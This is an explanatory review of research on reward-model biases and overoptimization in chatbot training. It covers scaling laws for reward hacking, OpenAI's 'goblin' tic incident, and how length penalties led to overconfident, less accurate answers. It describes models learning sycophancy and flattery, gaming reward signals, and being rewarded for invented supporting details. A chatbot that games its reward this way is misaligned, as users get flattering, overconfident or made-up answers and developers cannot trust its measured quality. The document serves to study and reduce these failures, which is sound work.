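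Sycophancy was again the hardest bias to reduce. Ordinary training lowered all three models' accuracy on RewardHackBench's sycophancy questions by 2 to 5 points. Training with targeted pairs left FsfairX 3.8 points and RM-Mistral 1 point above their original scores, but the Skywork model ended 2.4 points below its original score.

Biases can also be reduced without retraining. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusted only the final layer of five reward models to make their scores depend less on features such as length and sycophancy. The models' average accuracy on three bias benchmarks rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, compared with 2.0, 4.2 and 3.5 points after further training on rewritten answers.

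Gaebler and colleagues replaced the usual reward model with a weighted sum of 89 separately graded behaviours. When they fitted the weights to preferences generated by one language model, sycophancy received a positive weight. In one version, they required the weight on every undesirable behaviour to be zero or negative, so that biased preferences could not cause flattery to be rewarded directly.

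## What happens when a chatbot is trained against a biased reward model?

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested their reward models on ready-made pairs of answers and did not use the models to train a chatbot. Their study therefore can't show whether training with a reward model that favours jargon or vagueness would make a chatbot write that way. The evidence for that comes from other work.

### True quality rises, then falls

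Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy. They sample answers from the trained policy, calculate how many times more likely each one has become, and average the logarithms of these ratios. If training changed nothing, the KL divergence is 0. If the policy stopped giving half of its answers and became twice as likely to give each of the others, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

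The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which needs no training. The chatbot writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence from the chatbot's original distribution is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as the KL divergence grows. Having people rate all the answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimized a chatbot against each small model and checked the results with the gold model.

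The gold score first rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted it well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model and the method:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

In best-of-n sampling with a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score starts at 0, peaks at 1 when d = 2 (choosing among about 150 answers), and falls back to 0 when d = 4 (choosing among about 24 million). The small model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would not notice the decline.

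Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so d is not a fair way to compare the two methods.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those in the small reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the model learns that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any in the data. Gao and colleagues had observed this problem in other experiments. Random errors in the small model would not explain the fall. If its score were the gold score plus independent noise of equal variance (both roughly bell-shaped), half of every gain in the score would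 be real and the gold score would keep rising.

Their set-up leaves out bias in the labels. It treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so if that model scored flattery highly, flattery counted as quality. The curves show only the damage from learning the labels imperfectly, and any bias in the labels adds to that damage.

These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how the achievable gain depends on the amount of preference data as well. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain grows roughly in proportion to

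√(min(ln M, K))

If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of m answers beats the average by about √(2 ln m) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the data can't be used to identify anything better than the best of those. The KL limit, K, caps the gain in a similar way. A developer should let K grow with the logarithm of M, because a smaller K wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

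Adding more comparisons helps only slowly. Going from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested this range with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest model, the square-root formula explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and a plain logarithm explained 99.0%. The slow growth is therefore better established than the exact formula for that model, though the square root had a clearer advantage for the larger ones. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of existing answers, and left human preferences and policy training to future work. Their labels came from the gold model. If human annotators consistently favour jargon, more of their comparisons would only teach the reward model that preference more accurately.

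### How a small bonus becomes a habit

The curves describe overall quality. To see what happens to a single bias, consider the usual form of RLHF, which maximizes the reward minus β times the KL divergence. The number β sets how strongly the penalty holds the policy to its starting point. The best possible policy under this rule has a known form:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

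Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's answers contain a list, that the reward model gives lists a bonus of 0.5 points, and that answers with and without lists otherwise score equally. At β = 0.1, the bonus multiplies the odds of a list by exp(5), or about 148. The odds rise from 1:9 to about 16:1, so 94% of answers contain a list. At β = 0.5, the same bonus multiplies the odds by only 2.7, and the share rises to 23%.

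The table applies this formula to bonuses of different sizes. The bonus of 0.18 points is the earlier estimate for jargon.

| Bonus | Share of answers with the feature at β = 0.5 | Share at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 11% | 15% |
| 0.18 | 14% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 94% |
| 1 | 45% | over 99.9% |

Skew ignores how much higher one response scores than the other, so every bonus in the table gives a skew of 100% on otherwise equal pairs, even the bonus that barely changes the chatbot. Skew therefore can't predict how common a feature will become after training. Doubling all of a reward model's scores would have the same effect on the policy as halving β, but it would not change the reward model's skew or its accuracy on RewardBench.

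The formula gives the end point of ideal training, which real training may never reach. It also shows why the KL penalty doesn't target biases specifically. Raising the share of responses with lists from 10% to 94% takes a KL divergence of about 2, and the penalty for that divergence is the same whether it comes from adding lists or from giving better explanations. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, a stronger penalty worked much like stopping the training early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

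### Goblins in ChatGPT

Rare habits can also become more common. With a reward bonus of 0.5 at β = 0.1, a habit found in one answer in a thousand would end up in 13% of answers. A milder version of this seems to have happened in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026).

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the chatbot was oddly overfamiliar. The company checked for verbal tics and found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, mostly in metaphors. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time the company traced much of it to "Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so its responses averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions as other responses.

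The instructions for the Nerdy style asked for playful language, which explained part of the pattern. OpenAI then compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers with those words higher.

Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers with and without them. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop, in which developers reuse a model's answers as examples for later training. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the company found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics as well.

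OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress such mentions.

This is good evidence that rewarding one style can change a chatbot's behaviour elsewhere, but OpenAI does not describe a training run that removed only the goblin reward, or say whether the reward came from a model trained on human choices. Mentions of goblins are unusually easy to spot because a program can count the word. Vagueness could spread in the same way and go unnoticed for much longer.

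### When one bias replaces another

Correcting a reward model for a known bias may not stop overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a chatbot directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. They trained chatbots to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the reinforcement learning formula from 2022 fitted the results. Adding a length correction to one model did not prevent the fall and may have made it worse. Rafailov and colleagues concluded that training can exploit features other than length.

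Unwanted features are often correlated with each other and with quality, so if a developer stops rewarding one, training may push the policy towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution*, from May 2026, gives this problem its name.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter chatbot against a recent Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from an answer's score for every 100 tokens. They ran each version four times. The 8-point penalty is severe, because making an answer 50 tokens shorter gains it 4 points, enough to raise its predicted chance of being preferred from 50% to 98%.

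| | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended. But the chatbot also became more confident and got far more questions wrong on TriviaQA, an open-ended test of general knowledge. Its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have thought the correction was a success. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy roughly unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused both problems. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

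The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. This may well be right, but they did not directly test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. The gap between confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and 15 of those points came from lower accuracy, which a push towards confident wording doesn't obviously explain. The experiment therefore shows the harm more clearly than its cause. It also used only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training questions, and the 95% interval for the lowest TriviaQA score runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

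A second experiment tested two published corrections for length bias. The researchers generated 64 answers to each question and had five reward models pick the best one, a method called best-of-n sampling, with and without each correction. The first correction estimates how the score depends on length and subtracts that part. Across all answers to AlpacaEval questions, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same question, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Judged with an adjustment for length, the selected answers became worse for two of the five reward models and better for two.

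The second correction, the activation method by Fein and colleagues, improved the selected answers for four of the five reward models and made them worse for the fifth.

### What tests on fixed answers can miss

The researchers also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can reliably tell a successful correction from a harmful one. Suppose a developer corrects a reward model for length and uses it to train two chatbots. The first chatbot's long answers are mostly padding, while the second's tend to contain its most careful reasoning. Training shortens the answers of both, which improves the first chatbot and harms the second. Both were trained with the same reward model, so its results on any fixed test set can't distinguish the two cases.

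The proof constructs four such cases that differ only in the starting policy. In the first, quality improves and no other unwanted feature changes. In the second, quality improves but another unwanted feature shifts. In the third, called harmful substitution, another unwanted feature shifts and quality falls. In the fourth, called overcorrection, quality falls but no other unwanted feature shifts. Every score computed on the fixed answers is the same in all four cases, even if the test includes each answer's true quality. A second theorem shows that developers can tell the cases apart if they measure true quality and every unwanted feature in the trained chatbots' answers, before and after the correction.

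The first theorem shows that such cases exist, but not that they are common, and fixed tests are still informative. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) with ten reward models, in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance under best-of-n sampling and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Correlations of this size help in choosing between reward models, but are too weak to show that a particular correction worked.

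The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none that reported enough to rule out substitution. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, though in some cases the drop appeared only when the researchers repeated the test themselves. Twelve others reported better chatbots but tracked too few other features, and thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on a chatbot's quality.

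They recommend four checks for anyone who claims to have removed a bias:

1. Use the reward model before and after the correction to train a chatbot or select its answers, and compare the quality of the results.
2. Measure features that the correction did not target, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Report how widely the reward model's scores vary before and after, since a change of scale alters the policy even if every ranking stays the same.
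4. Repeat the test with at least two starting chatbots from different model families.

"Flattery, fluff and fog" also suggests applying the correction at partial strength if quality falls. An improvement at half strength, for example, would mean the original correction was too strong.

### Would CDA pass these checks?

The tests of CDA used fixed answers, both for the five biases and for RewardBench, so they can't rule out substitution. The length experiment doesn't show that CDA causes substitution either, because that experiment subtracted a fixed amount per token from the reward. CDA instead retrains the reward model on rewritten answers, which could teach it to distinguish padding from useful detail.

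The closest evidence comes from the length correction by Kim and colleagues, which also used rewritten answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that when they trained a chatbot with the corrected reward model, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19% to 37% and its answers became shorter. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single family of chatbots, and Kim and colleagues did not measure confidence, sycophancy or other features that might have shifted. CROME, the method with causal and neutral pairs, raised the same measure from 52.4% to 59.9%. It was also tested for changes in length and in refusals of harmless requests (which rose by less than one percentage point), but not in confidence. Substitution after CDA therefore remains untested.

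A direct test would train the same chatbot twice at the same β, once with one of the original reward models and once with the retrained version of that model. Researchers could then count all five features in the new answers, record stated confidence, and check accuracy on questions with known answers. The results would depend heavily on the size of any remaining bonus. If retraining cut a bonus for jargon from 0.5 points to 0.1, a chatbot that starts with jargon in 10% of its answers would end up using it in 23% instead of 94% at β = 0.1. If retraining overshot to a penalty of 0.1 points, the share would fall to about 4%, even where readers want technical terms.

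A reward model that penalises vague claims may push a chatbot towards specific ones, whether or not they are true. An audit by Wang and colleagues (2026), cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that the Skywork model from the length experiment already rewarded invented supporting details. If the reward models in the CDA study do the same, retraining them against vagueness could lead chatbots trained with them to make up more facts. Those chatbots would still score better on a test that only counts vague answers.
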